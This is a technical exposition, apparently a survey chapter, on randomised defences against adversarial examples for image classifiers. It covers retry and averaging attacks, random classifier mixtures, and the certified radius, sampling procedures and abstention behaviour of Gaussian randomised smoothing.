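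Their experiments on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, gave similar results. They tested BaRT, a defence that applies random image transformations in sequence, with up to six transformations. Retraining raised accuracy on clean images above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 or more, attacks aimed at a chosen class almost never worked before retraining but worked far more often afterwards.

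In the one-number example, a single straight boundary separates the classes, and a majority vote does not move it. Real networks have irregular boundaries. If adversarial examples lie in small pockets, as Szegedy and colleagues suggested, a vote over noisy copies can remove some of them. The theorem therefore does not show that voting is useless, and Gao and colleagues accept that randomised smoothing can still certify individual answers.

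### Trying the same input again

An attacker may not need a gradient at all. If the defence draws new noise for every query, an input that fails once may succeed the next time. When one try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in m independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

With p = 0.05 and m = 50, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A defence that stops 95% of single attempts therefore stops only about 8% of attackers who try 50 times.

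*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Nag Factor, after children who ask for something until their parents give in. It applies when queries are easy to make and carry little risk, and one success is valuable. This is often true for someone trying to get a banned image past an upload filter, but not for someone at a passport gate, where one failure brings a guard. An attacker who doctors a road sign gets a new try with every passing car, which is enough if they do not mind which car misreads it.

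Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. They ran a base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, divided the results into groups and took a majority vote in each group. They then calculated how often an image would get the right answer in every one of a series of votes. For comparison, they built a deterministic version that used the same noise for every query, so repeating a query never changed the answer. When the attacker could repeat queries, the randomised version was less accurate than the deterministic one at every group size they tried, including the 100 copies that Cohen and colleagues used.

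Voting helps greatly when the vote is lopsided. If the base classifier reads a stop sign correctly under noise with probability 0.90, an attacker facing one noisy run per try will probably see an error within seven tries, but a majority vote over 100 noisy copies will almost never be wrong. If the probability is only 0.55 and the other runs read "speed limit", then "speed limit" wins a vote of 100 copies about 13% of the time. Unless the system abstains on close votes, an attacker with 50 tries is nearly certain to see "speed limit" win at least once.

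Reusing the same noise stops an attacker from gaining by resubmission, but it does not remove the errors. Lucas and colleagues state that the deterministic version's accuracy is at least as high as the randomised version's over repeated tries. This holds on average over inputs, but not for every input. An input with a 5% chance of failure under fresh noise will either always fail or never fail under one fixed draw. An attacker with 50 unrelated inputs like this would still have roughly a 92% chance that at least one works.

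#### Removing the randomness

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness helps against a white-box attack by running PGD against random and fixed-noise versions of three defences. Randomised smoothing was equally robust with random or fixed noise once the vote included about five copies. Fixing the noise also made almost no difference to a defence that adds noise and then uses an energy-based model to push the image towards typical training data.

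DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to clean up noisy images), lost more accuracy. It was 88% accurate under attack with fresh noise and 67% with a single fixed draw. Alternating between two fixed draws gave 83%, and cycling through three restored 88%. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from removing the noise. The result may also mean the attack was weak. An attacker who knows the three fixed draws faces almost no uncertainty, so if the draws are as hard to beat as fresh noise, the attack may be failing to average over even three gradients.

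If randomised smoothing uses fixed noise, an attacker who knows the draws can tailor a change to those particular noisy copies, so the certificate no longer holds. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) suggests that this can be avoided. It gives a general method for making a noise-based classifier deterministic without reducing its performance, and applies the same idea to procedures that issue certificates.

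A deterministic defence is also easier to examine. Lucas and colleagues tested k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. They searched a grid of points around an image in up to six directions and compared the results with PGD. One run of PGD found 63% of the images known to be vulnerable, while the grid search found 95%. On an undefended network the figures were 92% and 98%. The defence had mostly made adversarial examples harder for PGD to find.

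### Later tests of randomised defences

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concluded that defences rarely benefit from randomness without a principled reason to use it. Newer results mostly agree. BaRT lasted three years before researchers broke it with a complicated adaptive attack, and *DRIFT* (2025) reports that BaRT's accuracy falls below 10% on two ImageNet-type networks when the attacker combines EOT with BPDA at a budget of 4 brightness steps. *DRIFT* claims about 60% accuracy for its own defence on one network under the same kind of attack, but that figure comes from the defence's developers, as BaRT's original figures did.

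*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) combines predictions on randomly altered copies of each input to protect networks that keep adjusting to new data after deployment. The method helped considerably against adversarial examples made for another network, but it kept only a small advantage over the unprotected network when the attacker averaged gradients over eight random copies at each step. The paper limits its claims to attackers who cannot see the model and describes defending against a fully adaptive attacker as an open problem.

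### Attackers who can only send queries

Noise is a greater obstacle to a query-only attacker, who has to infer slopes by changing the image slightly and comparing the scores before and after. Noise can easily hide the small difference in scores.

Suppose a change raises the score of the wrong class by 0.01, and noise gives each returned score a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.14. To reduce that to 0.01, the attacker has to average 200 pairs, or 400 queries, for one comparison. Recent query-only attacks usually need fewer than a thousand queries in total, so noise on this scale could make them impractical wherever the system limits or charges for queries.

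Gao and colleagues accept that random transformations help in this low-query setting, but they warn that an attacker may be able to work out which transformations the system uses and average over them offline on a substitute model. The defender can prevent this only by changing the set of transformations over time.

A defence can add noise to the input or to the scores. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) points out that altering the input may change the predicted class and so reduce accuracy on ordinary images, while altering the scores afterwards can leave the prediction unchanged. But a defence that never changes the prediction leaves every adversarial example misclassified, so an attacker who finds one with a substitute model can still use it.

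*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested the Square attack on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, with up to 1,000 steps and 10 queries averaged at each step. With this averaging, the attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against noise on the input, and about 70% against noise on the scores or inner activations. The paper proposes multiplying all the scores by a random factor instead, and claims that this still cut the attacker's success rate by around 45% or more. A wider range of factors gave better protection, because the attacker then needed more queries to estimate the true scores.

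*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) replaces random noise with a fixed distortion of the scores. Averaging removes variance but not a consistent bias, so an attacker who makes more queries still gets the same misleading direction. The defence held up against EOT and against an attack designed to learn a defence's patterns. The paper says these results fit its explanation but do not prove it.

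### When a random mixture beats a fixed classifier

Randomness also has a theoretical justification that does not depend on confusing the attacker's calculations. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) treat two-class classification as a game. The defender chooses a classifier and the attacker alters the inputs, with a small penalty either for each input altered or for the size of the changes. If both sides must choose fixed strategies, one side can always gain by switching. Pinot and colleagues also show that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case. On CIFAR-10, their mixture was 55% accurate under an adaptive version of PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training.

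Later work found such mixtures more vulnerable than their developers had claimed, as Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) note in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out exactly when a mixture helps. Their attacker pays no penalty and knows every classifier in the mixture, but not which one the system will draw. A mixture gains on an input if the attacker can fool several of its classifiers separately but cannot fool them all with the same change. They call the size of this gain the matching penny gap, after a game in which one player wins by guessing the other's choice. For each input,

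gap = (share of the mixture that some change can fool) − (largest share that a single change can fool).

The mixture's error rate under attack is then the average error rate of its members minus the average gap. The mixture beats the best available fixed classifier only if the average gap is larger than the amount by which the members' average error rate exceeds that classifier's error rate.

Suppose an attacker can make each of two road-sign classifiers misread the same 40% of signs. One change fools both classifiers on 10% of all signs, but the other 30% need a different change for each classifier. If the system picks a classifier at random for each sign, the gap is 0.5 on that 30% and averages 0.15 over all signs, so the error rate under attack drops from 40% to 25%. If the same changes fooled both classifiers on the full 40%, the gap would be zero and the mixture's error rate would stay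 at 40%.

With only two classes, however, a defender can always do at least as well without randomness. If a random classifier answers "stop" with probability h(x), the defender can build fixed classifiers that answer "stop" whenever h(x) exceeds a threshold t. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that the error rate of these fixed classifiers under attack, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, is no higher than that of the random one. At least one threshold must therefore be as good or better. For a classifier that adds noise to its input, a threshold of one half gives the smoothed classifier, so smoothing with the best threshold is always at least as robust as answering from a single noisy run. That threshold may not be one half, though, and a real system can only estimate h(x) by sampling.

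This result does not conflict with that of Pinot and colleagues, whose attacker is penalised for altering inputs. It also assumes that the defender can use the threshold classifiers, which may be more complex than the ones in the original mixture. It fails with three or more classes, where in some simple examples a random classifier outperforms every fixed one. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to study such cases for discrete sets of data.

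These theorems measure the average error rate when the attacker gets one try per input. Retries remove much of the advantage. On the 30% of signs where the two classifiers need different changes, a change that fools one of them has a 50% chance of success per try. Submitting it five times raises the chance of at least one misreading on those signs to 97%. The mixture's overall failure rate then rises from 25% to 39%, close to a single classifier's 40%.

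## The guarantee that Gaussian smoothing gives

Averaging and retries help an attacker when a defence answers from a few random draws. Randomised smoothing aims at the probabilities behind the draws, which do not change from one query to the next. For a base classifier f and an input x, the smoothed classifier g returns

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest,

where η is a draw of Gaussian noise at noise level σ, which is the same for all inputs. A working system can only estimate these probabilities, but the theorem is easier to follow with exact values.

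### The certified radius

Let p_A be the top-class probability and p_B the runner-up's probability, meaning that of the second most frequent class. Cohen and colleagues proved that g(x + δ) = g(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For example, 90% of draws fall below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

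With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

This shorter form also works with more than two classes if the defender treats all the other classes as one. The resulting radius is never too large, but it can be smaller than necessary. Suppose σ = 0.25 and the base classifier labels a sign "stop" with probability 0.9. The short form gives a radius of 0.32. If the remaining 10% is split evenly among five other classes, p_B is 0.02 and the full formula gives 0.42. Cohen and colleagues used the short form because most of the remaining probability usually went to one runner-up class.

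The short form certifies nothing when p_A is below one half, but the full formula can still certify a radius, as Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.10, the full formula gives a radius of 0.14 at the same noise level.

The theorem holds for any base classifier, whatever its size or design, even one that is itself random, like the networks with internal noise layers.

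### Why the radius is correct

In the two-class case, the base classifier assigns the label "stop" to noisy copies of a photograph of a sign with probability p_A, and an attacker then changes the photograph by δ. All the defender knows about the base classifier is p_A, so the proof is based on the worst classifier with that p_A, the one whose probability of "stop" falls furthest after the change. If "stop" is still the more likely label for that classifier, it is also the more likely label for every other classifier with the same p_A.

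1. **Compare the two clouds of noisy copies.** At any point z, the density of the altered photograph's cloud divided by the density of the original's is exp((2δᵀ(z − x) − ‖δ‖²) / (2σ²)). The only part that varies with z is δᵀ(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack.

2. **Find the worst classifier.** It has to answer "stop" on a region that holds a share p_A of the original cloud, and that region should hold as little of the altered cloud as possible. The best points for this purpose have the lowest density ratio, and they lie furthest back against the direction of the attack. The region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, which makes the worst classifier linear. Any other region with the same p_A gives up some points behind the boundary and takes in points beyond it, where the ratio is higher, so its probability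 of "stop" after the attack is at least as high.

3. **Place the boundary.** Measured along δ, the noise is a single bell curve with standard deviation σ. To leave a share p_A of it on the "stop" side, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x.

4. **Move the cloud.** The attack brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖. The probability of "stop" is now Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

5. **Require a majority.** This probability exceeds one half exactly when Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ is above zero, or when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

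Step 2 is a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which dates from 1933 and identifies the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart. A base classifier that answers differently on the two clouds is in effect a test for telling them apart. When the clouds overlap heavily, even the best test often fails, which limits how far the probabilities can change.

With more than two classes, the worst case has a second flat boundary, beyond which the base classifier returns the runner-up. The attack lowers Φ⁻¹ of the leader's probability by ‖δ‖/σ and raises Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's by the same amount. The gap between the two values therefore shrinks by 2‖δ‖/σ, which is why the full formula divides by two.

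### A radius of 0.32 in pixels

For σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, the two-class radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The formula in step 4 gives the lowest possible probability of "stop" after an attack of a given size.

| Size of the change, ‖δ‖₂ | Lowest possible probability of "stop" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 69% |
| 0.3 | 53% |
| 0.4 | 38% |

When brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a distance of 0.32 can change one colour value by about 82 of the 255 brightness steps, a hundred values by 8 steps each, or about 6,700 values by one step each. Few people would notice any of these changes in a full-size ImageNet photograph. The sticker change described earlier is nearly 80 times the distance this certificate covers.

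The radius depends heavily on p_A:

| p_A | Radius at σ = 0.25 | Largest change to one colour value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.03 | 8 steps |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 82 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 148 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.77 | 197 steps |

The formula also multiplies by σ, so more noise would give a larger radius if p_A stayed the same, but more noise usually lowers p_A. For a linear base classifier, the two effects cancel exactly. If a sign lies 0.32 from a flat boundary, p_A is 0.90 at σ = 0.25 and 0.74 at σ = 0.5, and the certified radius is 0.32 both times. Extra noise increases the radius only if p_A falls less than it would for a linear classifier.

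Larger images tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Cohen and colleagues show that doubling an image's height and width allows twice the noise and twice the radius for the same answer. The base classifier can average each block of four pixels, which halves the noise and so returns it to its old level. However, the larger radius is partly an effect of how distance is measured. Brightening every pixel by one step also has twice the ℓ2 norm in the larger image, so protection against that change is no better than before.

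### The same guarantee as a limit on steepness

Cohen and colleagues credit Levine and others and Salman and others with a more general result, published later in 2019. Let p(x) be the probability of any one class under noise. Then

|Φ⁻¹(p(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(p(x))| ≤ ‖δ‖₂ / σ.

Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, so at σ = 0.25 it can change by at most 4 per unit of distance. For class votes this follows from step 4, since the worst classifier lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by ‖δ‖/σ and no other classifier lowers it by more. The same limit holds when the base classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 and the defender averages the scores.

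Multiplying by σ shows that the certified radius falls by at most the distance the input moves. If a photograph of a sign has a certified radius of 0.32 and an attacker alters it by a distance of 0.1, the altered photograph still has a radius of at least 0.22.

This matters in practice because the system has access only to the photograph it receives, not the original. Suppose the received photograph has a certified radius of 0.32. If the attacker moved it by less than that, the original lies inside the certified ball and would have received the same answer. The defender can therefore rely on a certificate computed from a possibly altered input, as long as the attacker's budget is smaller than the radius.

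Unlike HyCAS, smoothing needs no limits on the individual layers, because the noise itself limits the steepness, however erratic the base classifier is.

### From differential privacy to the exact radius

The first proof of this kind came from research on privacy. Differential privacy is a way of adding noise to a computation on a database so that changing one record barely affects the distribution of the results. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. A randomised function A satisfies the definition with parameters β and γ if, for any inputs x and x′ within a set distance and any set S of results,

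P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^β · P(A(x′) ∈ S) + γ.

An attack within that distance can therefore lower the leading class's probability only so far and raise a rival's only so far. The leader keeps its place if

p_A > e^(2β) · p_B + (1 + e^β) · γ.

Lecuyer and colleagues stated this for average class scores, but it also holds for votes. More noise, or a smaller permitted change, allows smaller values of β and γ. For p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 0.25, the best values, β of about 0.94 and γ of about 0.07, certify a radius of 0.10.

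They called the method PixelDP. The defender could add the noise to the image or after an early layer, as long as the layers before the noise could magnify a change only by a known amount. Later layers needed no such limit, because further computation on a differentially private result cannot weaken its guarantee. They described PixelDP as the first certified defence to work on a network large enough for ImageNet. They also proposed that a system could use the certificate to act only on robust predictions, which amounts to abstaining on the rest.

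Li and others used the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to find a larger radius in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018). For two Gaussian distributions whose centres are ‖δ‖ apart, the divergence equals α‖δ‖²/(2σ²), where α is a parameter that the defender can tune. Running both distributions through the base classifier cannot increase the divergence, so the divergence between the class probabilities before and after the attack is at most this amount. They then calculated how large the divergence must be before a different class could become the most probable.

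The table applies all three bounds to the same sign, with p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 0.25.

| Bound | How it compares the two clouds | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | Differential privacy | 0.10 |
| Li and others | Rényi divergence | 0.26 |
| Cohen and colleagues | Worst base classifier | 0.32 |

The rows differ only in the proof, not in the smoothed classifier. The two earlier proofs lose some detail by reducing the difference between the clouds to one or two numbers, while the worst-case proof uses the full densities. *Position* also finds that the worst-case approach performs best of the three.

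That approach depends on a density ratio simple enough to show which points the worst classifier would choose. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, study attackers who also tamper with the training data. Their defence trains on random, noisy subsets of that data, which makes the ratio too complicated to handle directly, so they return to divergences, which they can calculate separately for each source of randomness and then combine. Some divergences can also give tight certificates, including the hockey-stick divergences, which are the quantities that differential privacy limits.

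### In what sense the bound is tight

Cohen and colleagues call their bound tight because nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. For any change longer than R, they construct a base classifier with these probabilities whose smoothed version gives a different answer after the change. In the two-class case, this base classifier is the linear one from the proof.

A particular network may well be robust far beyond the certified radius. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the certificate depends only on the probability p_A and treats the model as a black box, so it applies to any classifier without modification. The radius must therefore hold for the least favourable classifier with the same p_A, even if the real one is nothing like it.

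The certificate can cover only a tiny part of the smoothed classifier's robustness. Suppose the input is a single number and σ = 1. The base classifier returns class B between −0.61 and 0.61 and class A everywhere else. At x = 0, class A has a probability of 54% under the noise, so the certified radius is only 0.1. But class B is most likely at x = 0, and moving the input in either direction makes class A more likely. The smoothed classifier therefore returns class A everywhere, and no attack can change its answer.

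With a linear base classifier, by contrast, smoothing leaves the answers unchanged and the certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary, so an attacker can always succeed just beyond that radius. Neural networks fall between these two cases.

### Results on ImageNet

To test the theorem, Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on noisy photographs. They certified 500 ImageNet test images using 100,000 noisy copies of each, which took 110 seconds per image. The table gives accuracy without an attack, then certified accuracy at increasing radii.

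| Noise level σ | Accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

Raising the noise level σ from 0.25 to 1.00 allowed larger certificates, with 12% of images certified at radius 3, but reduced ordinary accuracy by 23 percentage points. Even radius 3 is only about an eighth of the length of the sticker change. The zeros are partly due to sampling, because 100,000 copies cannot establish a p_A high enough to certify a radius above about 3.8σ.

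At the time, no other certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with a leading alternative by Wong and others, using the same small network for both. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii, and it did better still with a larger network that the other method could not handle. However, each smoothing certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, while the alternative's certificates were certain.

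A certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier's answer stays constant within the certified radius, but that answer may be wrong. If the base classifier reads a faded stop sign as "speed limit" with probability 0.9, the smoothed classifier returns "speed limit" with the same certified radius of 0.32. A useless classifier that answered "stop" to every photograph would have an infinite radius.

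With σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies per image, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure returned the wrong class for 30% of ImageNet images. Nearly all of these errors came from the smoothed classifier itself rather than from sampling, and in each such case the classifier gives the same wrong answer everywhere within some distance of the image. Researchers can exclude these errors from certified accuracy because they have the correct labels for test images. A deployed system has no labels, so it cannot distinguish a certified error from a certified correct answer.

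### Beyond the certified radius

Cohen and colleagues also measured how far outside the certified ball attacks begin to succeed. They took images that the σ = 0.25 classifier had classified correctly with a certified radius R, and ran an attack similar to PGD with a larger budget. It succeeded on 17% of the images within 1.5R and on 53% within 2R. So for just over half of the images, the certified radius was at least half the true distance to an adversarial example. The other 47% are harder to interpret, because the attack may have missed adversarial examples within 2R.

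Delattre and colleagues give two reasons why smoothed classifiers withstand larger perturbations than their certificates guarantee. First, the usual estimates of the class probabilities are too conservative. Second, the proof allows for a worst-case base classifier that switches abruptly from "stop" to "speed limit" at its boundary, whereas a real network's class probabilities change gradually.

They calculate how much a limit on that abruptness helps if the defender averages the network's probabilities instead of counting votes. If a probability can change by at most L per unit of distance, going from 0 to 1 takes a distance of at least 1/L. The worst case is then a ramp of that width instead of a sudden step. In their illustration, L is 4 and σ is 0.12, so the ramp is about twice as wide as the noise level. Their formula then lowers the limit on the steepness of Φ⁻¹(p) from 8.3 to about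 7.0 where the probability is one half. When the noise is much wider than the ramp, the ramp has nearly the same effect as a step, and the advantage disappears.

Training with noise makes a network's output change less abruptly. For a 110-layer network, Delattre and colleagues estimated an L of 235 after ordinary training and 3.8 after training with σ = 1. A certificate needs a proven upper limit on L, but they estimated L by searching for the steepest places near each image, and such a search can miss a steeper one. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a proven limit, but for the network trained with σ = 1 it exceeds 100 billion.

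On CIFAR-10, the adjusted radii brought certified accuracy closer to the accuracy Delattre and colleagues measured under PGD. They present these radii as an approximation that helps explain the gap, not as a guarantee. They also say the measured accuracy is probably a little too high, because they did not attack the smoothed classifier directly. Some of the gap may therefore come from weak attacks.

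Differences in scoring can widen the gap further. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that observed robustness exceeded certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the large margin to its use of only 200 noisy copies per input. But the attacks were built against a different model and bounded in the ℓ∞ norm, while the certificates used the ℓ2 norm. Observed robustness also covered only inputs the system classified correctly before the attack, whereas certified accuracy covers all inputs. A classifier that was right on 80% of inputs, and whose answers no attack could change, would therefore have an observed robustness of 100% and a certified accuracy of at most 80%.

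## Estimating the vote by sampling, and why smoothed classifiers abstain

The certified radius depends on p_A, the share of all possible noisy copies of an image that the network labels "stop". No usable formula gives p_A exactly for a neural network, so a working system estimates it from a sample of votes. The system also needs a rule for deciding when the votes are strong enough to act on.

Cohen and colleagues supplied two procedures. PREDICT returns only a class and can work with few copies, while CERTIFY also returns a radius but needs many more copies. Either may return ABSTAIN instead. The defender sets a failure probability α, the permitted chance that an unlucky sample produces a wrong class or too large a radius. A class is wrong in this sense if it differs from the smoothed classifier's true answer, which may itself misread the sign. Cohen and colleagues normally used α = 0.001.

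### PREDICT

PREDICT has four steps:

1. Add fresh Gaussian noise to the image n times, run the base classifier on every copy, and count the votes for each class.
2. Find the two classes with the most votes, and call their counts n_A and n_B.
3. Calculate the probability that a fair coin, tossed n_A + n_B times, would give a split at least as uneven as n_A to n_B. This probability is the p-value.
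4. If the p-value is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise return ABSTAIN.

Unless the two counts are equal, the p-value in step 3 is

p-value = 2 · P(Binomial(n_A + n_B, ½) ≥ n_A).

The coin represents the case where the two leading classes are equally likely under noise. The formula doubles the probability because PREDICT picks the leader after seeing the votes, so a lopsided result in either direction would have produced an answer.

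The table gives the smallest winning vote for two classes and α = 0.001. The last column gives the abstention rates that Cohen and colleagues measured on unaltered ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.25.

| Noisy copies | Votes needed | Vote share needed | Abstention rate on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 67.0% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 553 | 55.3% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 5,166 | 51.7% | 1% |

The required lead over one half varies inversely with the square root of the number of copies, so halving the lead takes four times as many copies. Of the two road signs described earlier, the classifier answers for the one with 90 votes out of 100 and abstains on the one with 55.

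If the true p_A for "stop" is 0.55, abstaining when the vote is too close cuts the chance of a wrong answer from 13% to less than one in 50,000, because "speed limit" would need 67 votes to win. But PREDICT then abstains on this sign 99% of the time.

The failure probability applies to each run separately. On an exactly tied sign, each of the two classes has about a 0.04% chance of reaching 67 votes. An attacker who can submit such a sign 1,000 times, with new noise each time, has about a 35% chance of getting a chosen one of the two classes returned at least once. A defender can counter this by choosing a much smaller α. With 10,000 copies, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the number of votes needed to win only from 5,166 to about 5,245.

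PREDICT ignores votes for classes outside the top two. Suppose 100 copies give 40 votes to "stop", 12 to "speed limit" and 8 to each of six other signs. 52 flips of a fair coin would almost never split 40 to 12, so PREDICT returns "stop" even though most copies voted for something else.

### CERTIFY

CERTIFY also has four steps:

1. Make a small number of noisy copies (Cohen and colleagues used 100) and take the leading class as a guess.
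2. Make a much larger number n of new copies (they used 100,000) and count the votes k for the guessed class.
3. Calculate a lower bound on that class's probability, using the failure probability α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise return ABSTAIN.

The two samples have to be separate because the bound in step 3 is valid only for a class chosen before the count. A class may lead a sample partly by luck, so reusing the same votes would tend to overstate its probability. If the guess in step 1 is wrong, the second sample will nearly always leave that class below one half, and CERTIFY will abstain.

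The lower bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. It is the value p for which

P(Binomial(n, p) ≥ k) = α.

If the true probability were lower than this bound, a count of k or more would have a probability below α. The bound therefore exceeds the true probability in at most a fraction α of samples. It is 0.775 for 90 votes out of 100 and 0.897 for 90,000 out of 100,000.

CERTIFY treats all other classes as one, so it would abstain on the sign with 40 votes for "stop" however many copies it made. At n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, it abstains unless the guessed class gets at least 50,490 votes.

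### The limit on the radius

A unanimous vote does not prove that p_A is 1, because a larger sample might contain an exception. When all n copies agree, the Clopper–Pearson bound is α^(1/n), so the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is

R_max = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

The table shows the radius at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001 for a sign that gets 90% of the votes and for one that gets all of them.

| Noisy copies | Radius with 90% of the votes | Radius with all the votes |
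|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.32 | 1.09 |

For the 90% vote, the radius nearly reaches its true value of 0.32 with 10,000 copies, and more sampling adds almost nothing. For the unanimous vote, each tenfold increase in copies adds less to the radius than the one before. The resulting limit on the radius produced the zeros in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results at σ = 0.25.

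### Why a system abstains

The sample may simply be too small. With two classes and α = 0.001, PREDICT abstains with these probabilities:

| True p_A | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 0.70 | 22% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 0.60 | 91% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 0.55 | 99% | 56% | almost 0% |
| 0.51 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 90% |

A defender can eliminate most of these abstentions with more computation. On ImageNet, going from 100 copies to 10,000 reduced the abstention rate by 11 percentage points. Correct answers rose only from 65% to 69%, while wrong answers rose from 23% to 30%, because the smoothed classifier misclassified most of the photographs on which PREDICT had abstained at 100 copies. Cohen and colleagues concluded that a system loses little accuracy by using only 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds per photograph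 instead of 15.

The true vote may also be close. At p_A = 0.505, PREDICT needs more than 100,000 copies to have an even chance of answering, and at 0.5005 it needs more than 10 million. Even then, the answer would guarantee little robustness. With σ = 0.25, a p_A of 0.505 gives a certified radius of 0.003, which is too small to cover a change of one brightness step to a single colour value. Few ordinary photographs produce a vote this close, but an attacker can push a vote towards a tie.

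A system may abstain even when one class clearly wins the vote, because its operator requires a larger radius than the vote supports. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes this as the standard use of a certificate. To certify a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25, p_A must be at least Φ(0.5/0.25), or 0.977. The sign with p_A = 0.9 can't be certified at that radius, however many samples the system takes.

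Such a requirement can cause far more abstentions than PREDICT's test. In that paper's ImageNet experiment, the required radius was only 0.14, with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, and an image needed about 63% of nearly 2,000 votes to pass. Standard smoothing certified 70% of the images, so the system would abstain on the other 30%. More sampling would recover only the images near the threshold. Certifying the rest would require a base classifier that is more accurate on noisy images or a smaller required radius.

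An operator should know why the system abstained before choosing a remedy. For example, too small a sample can make the required radius impossible to certify. With 100 noisy copies and σ = 0.25, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.38, so a system that requires 0.5 abstains on every input.

### Reducing the number of copies

In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate that certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs would take more than 1,500 hours at CERTIFY's 2019 speed of 110 seconds each. Even a small CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds, which is too long for a car that must read a sign before passing it. Newer hardware helps, but a small device may have to run most of the noisy copies of an image one after another.

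#### Stopping early

A system that needs only a fixed radius can often stop sampling much sooner. To certify a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25, it needs a lower bound of 0.977 on the top class's probability. A unanimous vote reaches that bound after 301 copies, so the system can skip the remaining 99,699.

The system can choose a different sample size for each image. It draws a small pilot sample of noisy copies, uses it to estimate how many copies the image will need, and then draws that many new ones. The original guarantee still holds for every image as long as the final bound uses only votes from the new copies, because the system fixed their number before drawing them. A poor pilot estimate may cause the system to return a smaller radius or abstain, but it does not invalidate the certificate.

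Sequential tests check the votes as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. The ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't account for these repeated checks, each of which is another chance of a false result. If a system kept testing an exactly tied vote indefinitely, after every new copy, it would eventually declare a leader. Confidence sequences use wider bounds that are valid at all sample sizes at once, so a system can stop at any point and keep the full guarantee for each image.

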